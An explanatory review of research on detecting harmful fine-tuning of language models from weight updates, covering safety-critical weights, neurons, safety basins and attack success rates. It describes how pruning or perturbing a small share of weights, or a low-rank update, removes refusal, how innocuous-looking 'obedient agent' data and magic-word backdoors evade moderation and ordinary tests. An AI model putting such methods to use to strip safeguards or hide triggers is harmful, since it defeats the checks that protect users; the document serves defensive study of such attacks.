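# Sparse Safety-Critical Weights and Safety Basins as Signs of Harmful Fine-Tuning

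## What would it mean to read harm from a change in weights?

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an already trained language model to a new task or style. It can also weaken the model's refusal of harmful requests. A weight update is the difference between the model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Several research groups have asked whether the update alone is enough to tell a harmful fine-tune from an ordinary one.

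A test of this kind would be useful for models whose weights anyone can download, alter and republish. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training data behind a republished model may be unknown. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers.) Testing the model's behaviour covers only the prompts the testers included. A weights-only test needs neither the training data nor any prompts, but it does need a trusted copy of the original weights to subtract.

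### Weights, alignment and refusal

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Llama-2-7B, a model Meta released in 2023 that appears in much of this research, has about 7 billion of them. Most are in weight matrices, which are tables of numbers. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and its layers multiply that list by one matrix after another. The entry in row i and column j of a matrix sets how much the j-th input number contributes to the i-th output number.

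Developers usually build a chat model in two stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues text but has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Alignment then trains the base model to follow instructions, answer in ways people prefer and decline harmful requests. Llama-2-7B is a base model, and Llama-2-7B-chat is its aligned version.

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for five key steps to commit fraud. To refuse properly, a model has to process the request for a list of steps, recognize that fraud is illegal and harmful, and compose a suitable reply. Much of this is general language ability, so finding the weights behind refusal requires separating them from the weights behind the model's other abilities.

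### What fine-tuning changes

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write fine-tuning as a search for the update Δθ that minimises

```
sum over i of  −log p( aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ ; θ + Δθ )
```

Here θ stands for all the weights of the aligned model. Each training example i has a system prompt sᵢ (standing instructions from the developer), a user's message uᵢ and a target answer aᵢ. The search makes the target answers as probable as it can. The formula is the same whether the answers are recipes for soup or for explosives. If harmful training leaves a mark on Δθ, it must come from the direction in which the target answers move the weights.

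For a single matrix the update is ΔW. A toy matrix with nine weights shows the idea:

```
     before                  ΔW                    after

 0.5  -0.2   0.1       0.1   0.2   0.0       0.6   0.0   0.1
 0.3   0.8  -0.4   +   0.0   0.0   0.0   =   0.3   0.8  -0.4
-0.1   0.2   0.6      -0.2  -0.4   0.0      -0.3  -0.2   0.6
```

Four of the nine weights have changed. The rows of ΔW are 0.1, 0 and −0.2 times the same row, (1, 2, 0), so ΔW has rank 1. Rank is the number of independent directions in a matrix, and a 3-by-3 matrix can have rank 3 at most.

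Full fine-tuning can change every weight and puts no limit on the rank of ΔW. It takes a lot of computing resources for large models, so most people who adapt one use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a less demanding method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices B and A whose product is the update, so the new matrix is W₀ + BA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank of BA cannot exceed r. In the toy example, B is the column (0.1, 0, −0.2) and A is the row (1, 2, 0).

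For a three-by-three matrix, LoRA with r = 1 trains six numbers instead of nine. The saving is much larger for a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which has about 16.8 million entries. LoRA with r = 8 trains 65,536 numbers for it, one for every 256 entries. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of 12,288. LoRA users often adapt only some of the matrices, typically the "query" and "value" matrices of the attention layers, the parts of the model that combine information from different tokens. Once someone multiplies out BA and applies a fixed scaling factor, a LoRA update has the same form as a full update, a ΔW for each matrix, so the same test can in principle be applied to both.

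### How researchers score safety

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model does not refuse, or complies with. Despite its name, papers also report an ASR for plain requests with no attack. Wei and colleagues give three versions: one for plain requests, one for requests with an adversarial suffix (a string optimised to break refusal) and one for an attacker who manipulates how the model samples its words. An ASR of 20% can therefore mean quite different things in two papers.

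The simplest way to check whether a model refused is to search its answer for stock refusal phrases. Wei and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer contains none of them, as do Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. Both groups draw their requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions; Wei and colleagues use 100 of them, and Peng, Chen and colleagues use 80. Other groups use a classifier, a model trained to label answers as harmful or harmless. Bao and colleagues use the classifier from HarmBench, a standard test suite for attacks on language models.

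Qi and colleagues give the job to GPT-4. Their prompt contains the developer's usage policy, the request, the answer and a scale from 1 to 5, on which 1 means that the model declined or steered away and 5 that it did what the user asked without any deviation. They report the average score and also a "harmfulness rate", the share of answers that score 5. They then ran several scoring methods over the same answers from fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo:

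| Share of answers flagged | After 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | After Alpaca, 1 epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | 90.9% | 44.6% |
| OpenAI moderation classifier | 10.3% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4 judge, score of 5 | 91.8% | 31.8% |

(An epoch is one pass through the training data. Alpaca is a public set of everyday instructions with answers.)

The moderation classifier's figure is so low because it looks for toxic or explicit language, which working malware need not contain. Keyword matching can miss harmful answers and also flag harmless ones. One fine-tuned model gave directions for smuggling drugs past airport security, and the keyword method counted the answer as a refusal because it contained the word "illegal". Another model, asked to promote a fake betting system, wrote a post about responsible gambling, which the method counted as a successful attack because it contained no refusal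 phrase. Peng and colleagues found that the base model Llama-2-7B, given the chat version's prompt format, sometimes just repeated the safety instructions in the prompt, which the detector recorded as a refusal.

Model judges do better, though their agreement with human raters depends on the scale. Qi and colleagues measured agreement on 400 answers using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The GPT-4 judge and human raters reached a moderate 0.54 on the five-point scale and 0.79 when the scale was reduced to harmful or not. Newer judges are more consistent with one another. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, by Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), two judges from different model families agreed in 98.7% of cases on whether the LoRA models' answers complied.

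Some fine-tuned models stop writing sensible answers, which makes their safety harder to measure. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice science questions. The model then tended to answer safety prompts with a single letter too, and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labelled many of these letters unsafe. The choice of test requests can also determine whether a model appears more or less safe after fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B trained on school mathematics was safer than the original model on one benchmark and less safe on another.

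Measured safety also varies by chance. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the same training runs with only the random seed changed. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Cao and colleagues count a fine-tune as having weakened refusal if compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. In 4 of their 40 combinations of model and dataset, some repeat runs met that threshold and others did not. The safety labels used to check a weights-only test therefore contain errors too.

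### Two hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that harmful updates concentrate on a few safety-critical weights, meaning weights whose removal destroys refusal while leaving general ability mostly intact. It builds on work by Wei and colleagues, who traced refusal in the Llama-2 chat models to about 3% of the weights and suggested that this sparsity may help explain why fine-tuning breaks safety so easily. If refusal in the toy matrix depended on the middle entry of the bottom row, a test built on this hypothesis would flag ΔW, because ΔW changes that entry the most, by −0.4.

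The second hypothesis is that harmful updates move a model out of a "safety basin" and benign updates do not. We can treat a model as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, so that an update is a step from one point to another. The step in the toy example has length 0.5, the square root of 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.4². Peng and colleagues found that aligned models sit inside a safety basin, a region of this space in which random changes to the weights leave measured safety nearly unchanged. They report that a model stays safe as long as fine-tuning keeps it inside the basin.

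Both hypotheses go further than the findings behind them. Wei and colleagues wanted to explain why alignment is brittle, and Peng and colleagues wanted to measure how risky it is to fine-tune a given model. For either hypothesis to identify harmful updates, those updates must touch the critical weights (or leave the basin), and benign updates must mostly not do so. Evidence about harmful updates alone is not enough, because every fine-tune might have the same effect.

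### Harmful training and unsafe outcomes

A "harmful update" can mean one whose training objective was harmful, because the target answers taught the model to do harm, or one whose outcome was unsafe, because the model complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning than before. Bao and colleagues define the objective by the behaviour that the target answers train the model to produce, so the prompts alone don't show whether the objective is harmful. For example, fine-tuning on a thousand requests for help with fraud is safety training if each request is paired with a refusal.

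A fine-tuning objective can also be harmful without looking harmful. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples that taught a model to call itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and to carry out innocuous instructions with an eager opening line. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor their own GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. After ten epochs of training on these examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 5 for harmfulness on 87.3% of the harmful requests. This fine-tune counts as harmful because the examples taught the model to obey any order.

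Fine-tuning on harmful examples may not produce a model that behaves harmfully in ordinary tests. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues mixed 100 harmful examples, each with three "magic words" added to the request, with 100 examples of refusal. The resulting model had a harmfulness rate of 4.2% on ordinary test requests, close to the original model's 1.8%, but 63.3% when the magic words were added. Such hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) notes that tests on ordinary inputs do not find it. Harm can also go undetected when harmful examples are a small share of the training data. In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) mixed harmful medical advice into training data and first detected harm in the model's answers when the advice made up 7.5% of the mix, though a weak effect would be easy to miss with only 30 test prompts.

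Conversely, benign data can erode refusal. When Cao and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct how to rob a bank, it refused. After a short round of LoRA fine-tuning on Alpaca, its answer began with advice on planning the robbery.

Crossing objective with outcome gives four cases:

| | Refusal holds on the safety test | Unsafe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful fine-tune** | | |
| **Benign fine-tune** | | |

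Each cell should record whether the update changes safety-critical weights and whether it moves the model out of the safety basin. If the two cells in the top row look alike and differ from the bottom row, the weights carry information about the objective. If the right-hand column differs from the left instead, the weights carry information about the outcome. A test based on them would then flag the well-meaning Alpaca user along with the attacker, but pass the backdoored model.

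### Errors and AUROC

A test based on the first hypothesis would wrongly flag a benign fine-tune that happened to change the critical weights (a false positive) and miss a harmful one that left them alone (a false negative). How many errors of each kind a test makes depends on how common harmful fine-tunes are. Suppose a website hosts 1,000 benign fine-tunes and 10 harmful ones, and a test flags 9 of the harmful ones and 5% of the benign ones. It flags 59 fine-tunes in total, 50 of which are benign.

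Most tests give a score, and the user picks a threshold above which to flag a case as harmful. To compare tests without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. If three harmful updates score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three benign ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the harmful update scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 1 means the test separates the two groups perfectly, 0.5 means it does no better than chance, and a value well below 0.5 means it tends to score benign cases higher than harmful ones.

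A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable threshold. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests using an aligned model's internal state just before it answers, then applied it unchanged to fine-tuned versions of the model. The AUROC never fell below 0.98, but in the versions whose refusal had weakened, the old threshold missed a median of 39% of the harmful requests. The scores in those versions had all drifted downwards, which caused the misses, but had mostly kept their order, which kept the AUROC high. An AUROC also applies only to the two groups it was computed on. A test may separate harmful from benign training almost perfectly and still do poorly at separating models that refuse from models that comply.

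## How few weights does refusal depend on?

A test based on the first hypothesis needs a list of safety-critical weights to check an update against. Wei and colleagues made such lists for Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat. When they removed about 3% of a model's weights (by setting them to zero), or about 2.5% of its ranks, the ASR rose from 0 to over 90%, but the model kept much of its general ability. Three per cent of Llama-2-7B is still some 200 million weights. Other reasonable methods would have given a smaller or larger share.

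### Scoring the weights

Testing a model after removing each of its 7 billion weights in turn is impractical, so Wei and colleagues borrowed scores from pruning, which makes a model smaller by deleting its least useful weights. They looked for the weights with the highest scores, rather than the low-scoring ones that pruning removes.

Their main score, SNIP, starts from the loss L, which is −log of the probability that the model gives to a particular response:

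```
score(Wᵢⱼ) = average over examples of | Wᵢⱼ · ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ |
```

The gradient ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −Wᵢⱼ, so multiplying the gradient by −Wᵢⱼ estimates the effect on the loss. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.04 scores 0.02, and removing it should raise the loss by about that much. If the response in the example is a refusal, a higher loss means the model is less likely to refuse in those words. The estimate ignores how weights interact, so a high score is only a prediction until someone removes the weights and tests the model.

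The second score, Wanda, needs no gradient:

```
score(Wᵢⱼ) = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖
```

Xⱼ lists the values of the matrix's j-th input at every token of the example responses, and ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. A weight of 0.5 whose input takes the values 3 and 4 at two tokens scores 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. A weight whose input is always zero scores 0, however large the weight is, because it contributes nothing. Wanda measures a weight's effect on the output of its own matrix, whereas SNIP measures its effect on the model's final answer. SNIP did slightly better in early trials, so Wei and colleagues used it for their main results on single weights.

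Their third method, ActSVD, identifies important directions in a matrix's output, meaning those along which the outputs are largest. It collects the inputs X that the matrix W receives during the example responses, computes the outputs WX, and uses a singular value decomposition to find these directions. If the columns of U are the top r directions, the matrix UUᵀW keeps only the part of each output that lies along them. No matrix of rank r or less comes closer to the original outputs on those examples, measured by the sum of squared differences. Each direction accounts for one rank of the matrix, and a matrix in Llama-2-7B-chat has up to 4,096 ranks.

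### Separating refusal from general ability

Many weights that score high on refusals are ones the model needs to write any sentence. Wei and colleagues therefore scored the weights twice, once on safety data and once on utility data. The safety data paired 420 AdvBench requests with refusals written by Llama-2-7B-chat, and they kept a separate 100 requests for testing. For the utility data, they filtered anything related to safety out of a cleaned version of Alpaca.

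For single weights they used a set difference. In each row of a matrix, they took the top q% of weights by safety score and struck out any that were also in the top p% by utility score. An invented row of ten weights shows how this works:

| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 9 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Utility score | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 2 |

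With q = 30, the safety list contains weights 1, 5 and 3. With p = 20, the utility list contains weights 8 and 1. Excluding weight 1, which is on both lists, leaves weights 3 and 5 as safety-critical, or 20% of the row. Weight 1 has the highest safety score, but it is also the second most important weight for ordinary tasks, so removing it from the model would damage both safety and performance on those tasks.

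For directions, the counterpart of the set difference is an orthogonal projection:

```
part to remove = (I − Πᵘ) Πˢ W
```

Πˢ is the projection that keeps only the directions that matter most for safety, and Πᵘ does the same for utility. I is the identity matrix, so I − Πᵘ removes the utility directions. Read from right to left, the formula keeps the part of W's output that lies along the safety directions, then removes any of it that lies along the utility directions. Wei and colleagues subtract the result from W.

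Suppose a matrix's output has two coordinates, ordinary tasks depend on the first, and refusal depends on the direction (0.6, 0.8). During a refusal the output is (3, 4), which lies entirely along the safety direction. Setting the first coordinate of this safety component to zero leaves (0, 4), and subtracting that from the output gives (3, 0). The first coordinate of the output stays the same for every input, so anything that depends only on that coordinate is unaffected.

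The part of the weights to remove can have a very low rank, and the change then has the same form as a LoRA update. A low-rank update can therefore remove much of a model's refusal.

### What happened when they removed the weights

Wei and colleagues measured general ability as the average accuracy on six standard tests of reading, common sense and school science. The unmodified Llama-2-7B-chat scored 0.58. They tried many values of p and q, from 0.1 to 90, and these are some of the best results for the 7B model:

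| Removed from Llama-2-7B-chat | ASR, plain requests | ASR, adversarial suffix | ASR, manipulated sampling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63% of weights | 10% | 97% | 86% | 0.54 |
| 0.86% of weights | 6% | 97% | 89% | 0.58 |
| 2.03% of weights | 81% | 97% | 92% | 0.51 |
| 2.41% of weights | 92% | 97% | 95% | 0.51 |
| 6 of 4,096 ranks | 71% | 97% | 92% | 0.58 |

The 13B model behaved similarly. Removing 1.72% of its weights gave an ASR of 96% on plain requests with an accuracy of 0.54.

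When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores without sparing those that also mattered for utility, refusal disappeared but accuracy fell to about 0.35. Removing the single top-ranked safety direction from each matrix lowered accuracy to 0.38. Random guessing would score about 0.375, because three of the six tests offer two possible answers and the other three usually offer four. These models had therefore lost nearly everything the tests measure. Their ASR means little, because the keyword method counts even gibberish as a successful attack.

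In the successful cases, the score fell from 0.58 to 0.51, losing 7 of the roughly 20 points that separated the original model from random guessing. The model in the 3% result therefore stopped refusing but also lost about a third of its measured advantage over chance.

Wei and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing the weights with the lowest safety scores. On the 7B model, accuracy stayed above 0.5 and resistance to manipulated sampling improved slightly, whereas removing just 10% of weights at random lowered accuracy below 0.5 and weakened refusal. The scores therefore distinguish weights that matter for refusal from weights that don't, although on the 13B model, removing the weights with the lowest Wanda scores made attacks easier.

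### Where refusal and general ability overlap

The table also shows that refusal and ordinary tasks share many of their most important weights. For the 2.41% row, Wei and colleagues took the top 5% of weights by safety score and excluded any that were also in the top 5% by utility score. That left 2.41% of all weights, so more than half of the weights that mattered most for refusal were also among those that mattered most for ordinary tasks. If the two rankings were unrelated, only about one in twenty of them would have overlapped.

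Each layer of a language model contains an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Wei and colleagues found less overlap between the two lists in the MLP matrices than in the attention matrices. They measured the overlap in each matrix with the Jaccard index, the number of weights on both lists divided by the number on at least one. (In the invented row, the lists {1, 3, 5} and {1, 8} share one weight out of four, so the index is 0.25.) Comparing the top 100 safety directions with the top 100 utility directions gave the same pattern. Refusal seems easier to separate from other abilities in the MLPs.

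Wei and colleagues also tried probing, a common alternative in which researchers train a simple classifier on a model's internal numbers to see what information they contain. The attention parts of Llama-2-7B-chat have 1,024 "heads", which work in parallel. For each head, they trained a classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. About half of the classifiers were right more than 95% of the time, and the worst was right 78% of the time. Wei and colleagues then removed the heads with the most accurate classifiers, from 10 to 300 at a time. At any given level of accuracy on ordinary tasks, this weakened refusal less than removing the weights found by set difference.

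Probing failed because information about harmfulness is present almost everywhere in the model, so finding it in a head does not show that the head helps to produce a refusal. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) describes a possible division of labour in which MLP neurons only transform a signal that other parts of the model have already produced. An MLP neuron processes one token position at a time and cannot compare tokens, so it cannot identify which word in a request is harmful. The paper selects safety neurons by how far their output moves the model's internal state towards refusal, which is closer to what Wei and colleagues wanted to know than whether a head can distinguish harmful from harmless requests.

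### What the 3% depends on

The number of safety-critical weights in the invented row depends on q and p, even when the scores stay the same. With q = 30 and p = 20, two of the ten weights were safety-critical. Raising p to 50 also removes weight 5, which leaves one. Raising q to 40 with p back at 20 adds weight 10, which makes three.

In the real experiment, Wei and colleagues looked for sets containing less than 3% of the weights and highlighted those that kept accuracy above 0.5. The result changes if less accuracy loss is allowed. Among the combinations they list for the 7B model, the one that kept accuracy at 0.58 raised the ASR on plain requests to only 6%. The result also depended on the kind of attack. Removing under 1% of the weights was enough if the attacker also added an adversarial suffix or manipulated the sampling.

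The 2.5% figure for ranks is just as flexible. It refers to changes of rank below 100 in matrices of rank 4,096, but removing 6 ranks (about 0.15% of the total) from the 7B model damaged refusal of plain requests slightly more than the best changes of rank 96, which gave an ASR of 68%. A share of ranks is not comparable with a share of weights, because a change of rank 6 can alter every entry in a matrix. Removing ranks also damaged refusal of plain requests less than removing weights did, particularly in the 13B model, where four of the five best combinations gave an ASR of 30% to 41%. The fifth reached 91%, but accuracy fell to 0.52.

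The scoring rule can change the answer by more than a factor of ten. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, compared several rules on newer models. They added random noise to the weights that each rule ranked highest and asked GPT-4o to judge the answers. Their own rule, expected safety impact (ESI), estimates how strongly a weight affects a safety classifier's verdict on the model's answers and adjusts for how much weights of that kind vary. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had an ASR of 15.3% on HarmBench before any change, they found:

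| Share of weights disturbed | Chosen at random | Wanda | SNIP | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15.3% | 27.5% | 28.2% | 42.4% |
| 1% | 15.6% | 36.8% | 37.6% | 59.1% |
| 5% | 16.5% | 45.6% | 47.8% | 62.0% |

Disturbing the 0.1% of weights chosen by ESI did nearly as much damage as disturbing the 5% chosen by SNIP. None of the rules in this comparison excluded weights that matter for utility, so these percentages aren't directly comparable to the 3% for Llama-2. The most consistent result was that disturbing even 5% of the weights made almost no difference when they were chosen at random. Refusal therefore depends on some weights far more than on others, whichever rule picks them out.

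ESI also found that the location of the critical weights depends on the kind of model. In ordinary models, many were in the middle layers, especially in the attention "value" matrices. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs, they were mostly in the MLPs of the late layers. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, was also harder to disrupt. Disturbing the top 1% of its weights, ranked by SNIP, raised the ASR on HarmBench from 3.2% to 9.8%.

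The same group showed that changing a small share of weights is also enough to add refusal. They trained the base model Llama-3-8B on safe responses for 100 steps, updating only the 1% of weights ranked highest by ESI. Its ASR on WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial requests, fell from 62.5% to 19.1%. Training a random 1% lowered it only to 55.6%.

### Counting neurons

Wei and colleagues call each weight a "neuron", but most researchers use the word for one of the intermediate numbers that an MLP computes. Llama-2-7B has 11,008 of these neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 352,000 in total. Each neuron has 12,288 weights, which determine when it is active and what it adds to the model's internal state.

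In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons that safety training changes. They trained the base models Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B first to follow instructions and then to avoid harmful answers. They compared each neuron's activity while the model was writing answers, before and after the safety training, and chose the neurons with the largest average difference as candidate safety neurons.

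To test the candidates, the researchers ran the two versions of a model side by side. For each token of the answer, they copied the activity of the chosen neurons from the safety-trained version into the version without safety training, which then chose the token. Copying about 20,000 neurons recovered more than 90% of the effect of safety training. That was 5.7% of the neurons in Llama-2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers had no effect.

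The 90% figure comes from one set of test requests. Chen and colleagues scored answers with a model that gives safer text lower scores. On HarmBench, a different set, Llama-2 scored 5.0 before safety training and −11.0 after it. Copying the neurons lowered the score from 5.0 to −8.0, about 81% of the drop that safety training produced. For Gemma, it was about 71%.

Twenty thousand neurons together have about 246 million weights, or 3.6% of Llama-2-7B. The similarity to Wei and colleagues' 3% is probably a coincidence, because the two groups tested different things. Wei and colleagues found weights that an aligned model needs in order to refuse, while Chen and colleagues found neurons whose activity is enough to make an unaligned model safer. Chen and colleagues' training method also left the original weights alone and only rescaled the activity of MLP neurons, so whatever the model learned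 about safety had to show up in those neurons. Commercial developers usually train all the weights, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how this would affect the result.

Chen and colleagues found that the set of safety neurons was stable across five training runs with different random seeds, with the lists overlapping by more than 95%. However, the top neurons promote conjunctions, closing brackets and words about food, none of which has an obvious connection with safety.

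The safety neurons were also largely the same as the neurons that changed when Chen and colleagues trained the models to be helpful instead, with about 15,000 neurons in both sets. Copying the activity of these shared neurons from a helpful model into a safe one made the safe model more helpful but less safe, and copying in the other direction had the opposite effect. Both kinds of training therefore involve the same neurons but require different activity from them. This is a problem for the first hypothesis, because fine-tuning a model purely to make it more helpful may change the same neurons that a test checks.

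Other groups define safety neurons differently. *SafeSeek* (2026) compares Chen and colleagues' definition with a later one that requires a neuron to be active on harmful requests and inactive on harmless ones. A neuron can meet one definition without meeting the other. Some form of subtraction is still common. For example, *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) drops any candidate neuron that is also important on harmless inputs.

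*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) reports that later studies generally put the share at less than 1%, but disagree about whether the MLPs or the attention parts matter more. It also shows that the list of safety neurons depends on the language of the test requests. The safety neurons for English overlapped considerably with those for other widely used languages, but much less with those for languages with little training data. A list drawn up from English requests, like those in AdvBench, may therefore miss neurons that refusal depends on in other languages.

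### Enough to trigger refusal

The small shares in some recent work answer a different question from the one Wei and colleagues asked. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, describe a defence against adversarial prompts that relies on very few neurons. They recorded how active each neuron was on 200 harmful requests, 200 harmless ones and 200 exam questions, and then applied three filters. A neuron had to be more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones, and the difference had to pass a statistical test with a correction for the huge number of neurons tested. The third filter used the ratio

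```
ρ = (μ_exam − μ_harmless) / (μ_harmful − μ_harmless)
```

where each μ is the neuron's average activity on one set of prompts. Suppose that a neuron averages 1 on harmless requests and 3 on harmful ones. If it averages 1.4 on exam questions, ρ is 0.2 and the neuron stays. If it averages 2.6, ρ is 0.8 and the neuron goes, because it responds to difficult material in general. The cut-off is 0.5.

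Zhao and colleagues ranked the remaining neurons by how well their activity separates harmful requests from harmless ones, measured by AUROC. They kept the top 2,500 in Qwen2.5-7B (0.23% of the total) and the top 5,000 in Qwen2.5-32B (0.14%). They count two neurons where Chen and colleagues would count one. When a detector flags a request as harmful, the defence holds these neurons at their usual level for harmful requests, and the model refuses. The average ASR over four kinds of attack fell from 24.1% to 2.0% in the smaller model and from 17.2% to 0.8% in the larger.

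These percentages show how few neurons can set off a refusal, but refusal may depend on far more, so removing those few might not stop the model from refusing. Zhao and colleagues also chose the number of neurons in advance. They report that almost every neuron responds differently to harmful and harmless requests, so the scores have no natural cut-off.

Their comparison with probing, an older selection method, again shows the value of separating safety from utility. In Llama-3.1-8B, they held the chosen neurons at the "harmful" level for every request, without a detector. With 1,000 neurons chosen by their method, the ASR was 1.1%, and the model wrongly refused 8.8% of ordinary requests. With 10,811 neurons chosen by probing, the ASR was 0.1%, but the model refused half of ordinary requests.

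### Layers

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's internal states on different requests and identified a group of adjacent layers near the middle as critical to safety. The locations of the neurons that Zhao and colleagues selected are fairly consistent with this finding. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, most were in the middle layers, with a peak around layers 12 to 16. In Qwen2.5-7B, most were in layers 15 to 21. Almost none were in the early layers of any of the three models.

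Layers are too large a unit for measuring how sparse refusal is. Each layer of Llama-2-7B holds about 3% of the model's weights, as many as the entire critical set that Wei and colleagues found spread across all the layers. A weights-only test that checked several middle layers for changes would flag nearly any fine-tune, because full fine-tuning and most LoRA set-ups change every layer.

### Sparsity as a product of training

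If refusal depends on few weights, ordinary safety training may be the reason, because it rewards a model for refusing regardless of how many weights contribute. Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mask2Shield*, changed the training so that a small set of neurons was no longer enough for refusal. They identified the neurons most closely associated with harmful requests and switched them off whenever the model trained on such a request, so that it had to learn to refuse with the rest. On harmless requests, they left all neurons on and trained the model to answer as the original model did.

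They then tested the newly trained model against an attacker who searches it for safety neurons and deletes any found. Across ten models from five families, the attack succeeded on 80 to 279 of 313 harmful requests before the training and on 1 to 44 afterwards.

A comparison on three of the models shows which part of the training mattered. All the versions trained on the same examples, and the numbers are successful attacks out of 313:

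| Model | Original | Trained with all neurons on | Trained with random neurons off | Trained with safety neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 253 | 220 | 209 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 236 | 120 | 103 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 260 | 225 | 217 | 4 |

Extra refusal training left the models almost as dependent on a few neurons as before in two of three cases, and switching off random neurons added little. Refusal spread to more neurons only when training removed the ones it had relied on. Ying and colleagues also deleted growing numbers of safety neurons from a trained Llama-3.2-1B, and the model lost the ability to write coherently before it lost the ability to refuse. With 5% deleted, the attack succeeded on 18 requests, and about a third of the model's answers no longer made sense. With 10% deleted, none of its answers made sense.

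The training made some models worse at other tasks. Gemma-7B's score on school mathematics, for example, fell from 33% to 26%, though Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 74% to 79%. Ying and colleagues tested only deleting neurons, so their results don't show that a model with widely spread refusal would also withstand fine-tuning. The results do suggest that sparsity is a feature of particular models and that developers can reduce it. A test built on the first hypothesis would need a new list of critical weights for every aligned model, and a model trained in this way may not have a short list.

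## Must a fine-tune change those weights to undo refusal?

Removing the safety-critical weights destroys refusal, but a model might also stop refusing while those weights keep their original values. Suppose a model refuses whenever its "refuse" signal is stronger than its "comply" signal. One weight, equal to 3, sets the "refuse" signal, and another, equal to 1, sets the "comply" signal. Setting the first weight to zero ends refusal but setting the second to zero does not, so a removal experiment would list only the first as safety-critical. Yet raising the second weight to 4 also ends refusal, without changing the first.

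Removal experiments only show what happens when weights are set to zero, whereas fine-tuning can raise or lower any weight. To test whether fine-tuning must change the critical weights to undo refusal, researchers freeze them, holding them at their original values while the rest of the model trains.

### Freezing individual weights

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca. They froze a growing share of the weights, starting with the most safety-relevant, and measured the ASR on plain requests:

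| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.61% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.22% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.83% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.05% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.27% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

The smallest frozen share is about three times the size of the critical set and should contain it, since the critical weights came from roughly the top 5% by safety score. Freezing that share made no difference to the ASR after fine-tuning on 100 examples. Freezing two thirds of the model lowered the ASR by only five points, because about 2.2 billion weights could still be trained.

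Freezing helped more after 10 examples, when it lowered the attack success rate from 53% to 23%. The experiment didn't include a run that froze randomly chosen weights for comparison, so part of that drop may simply come from training fewer weights.

The Alpaca examples are benign, so these runs belong in the "benign fine-tune, unsafe outcome" cell. They show that a model can lose refusal even when its critical weights don't change and nobody is trying to remove refusal.

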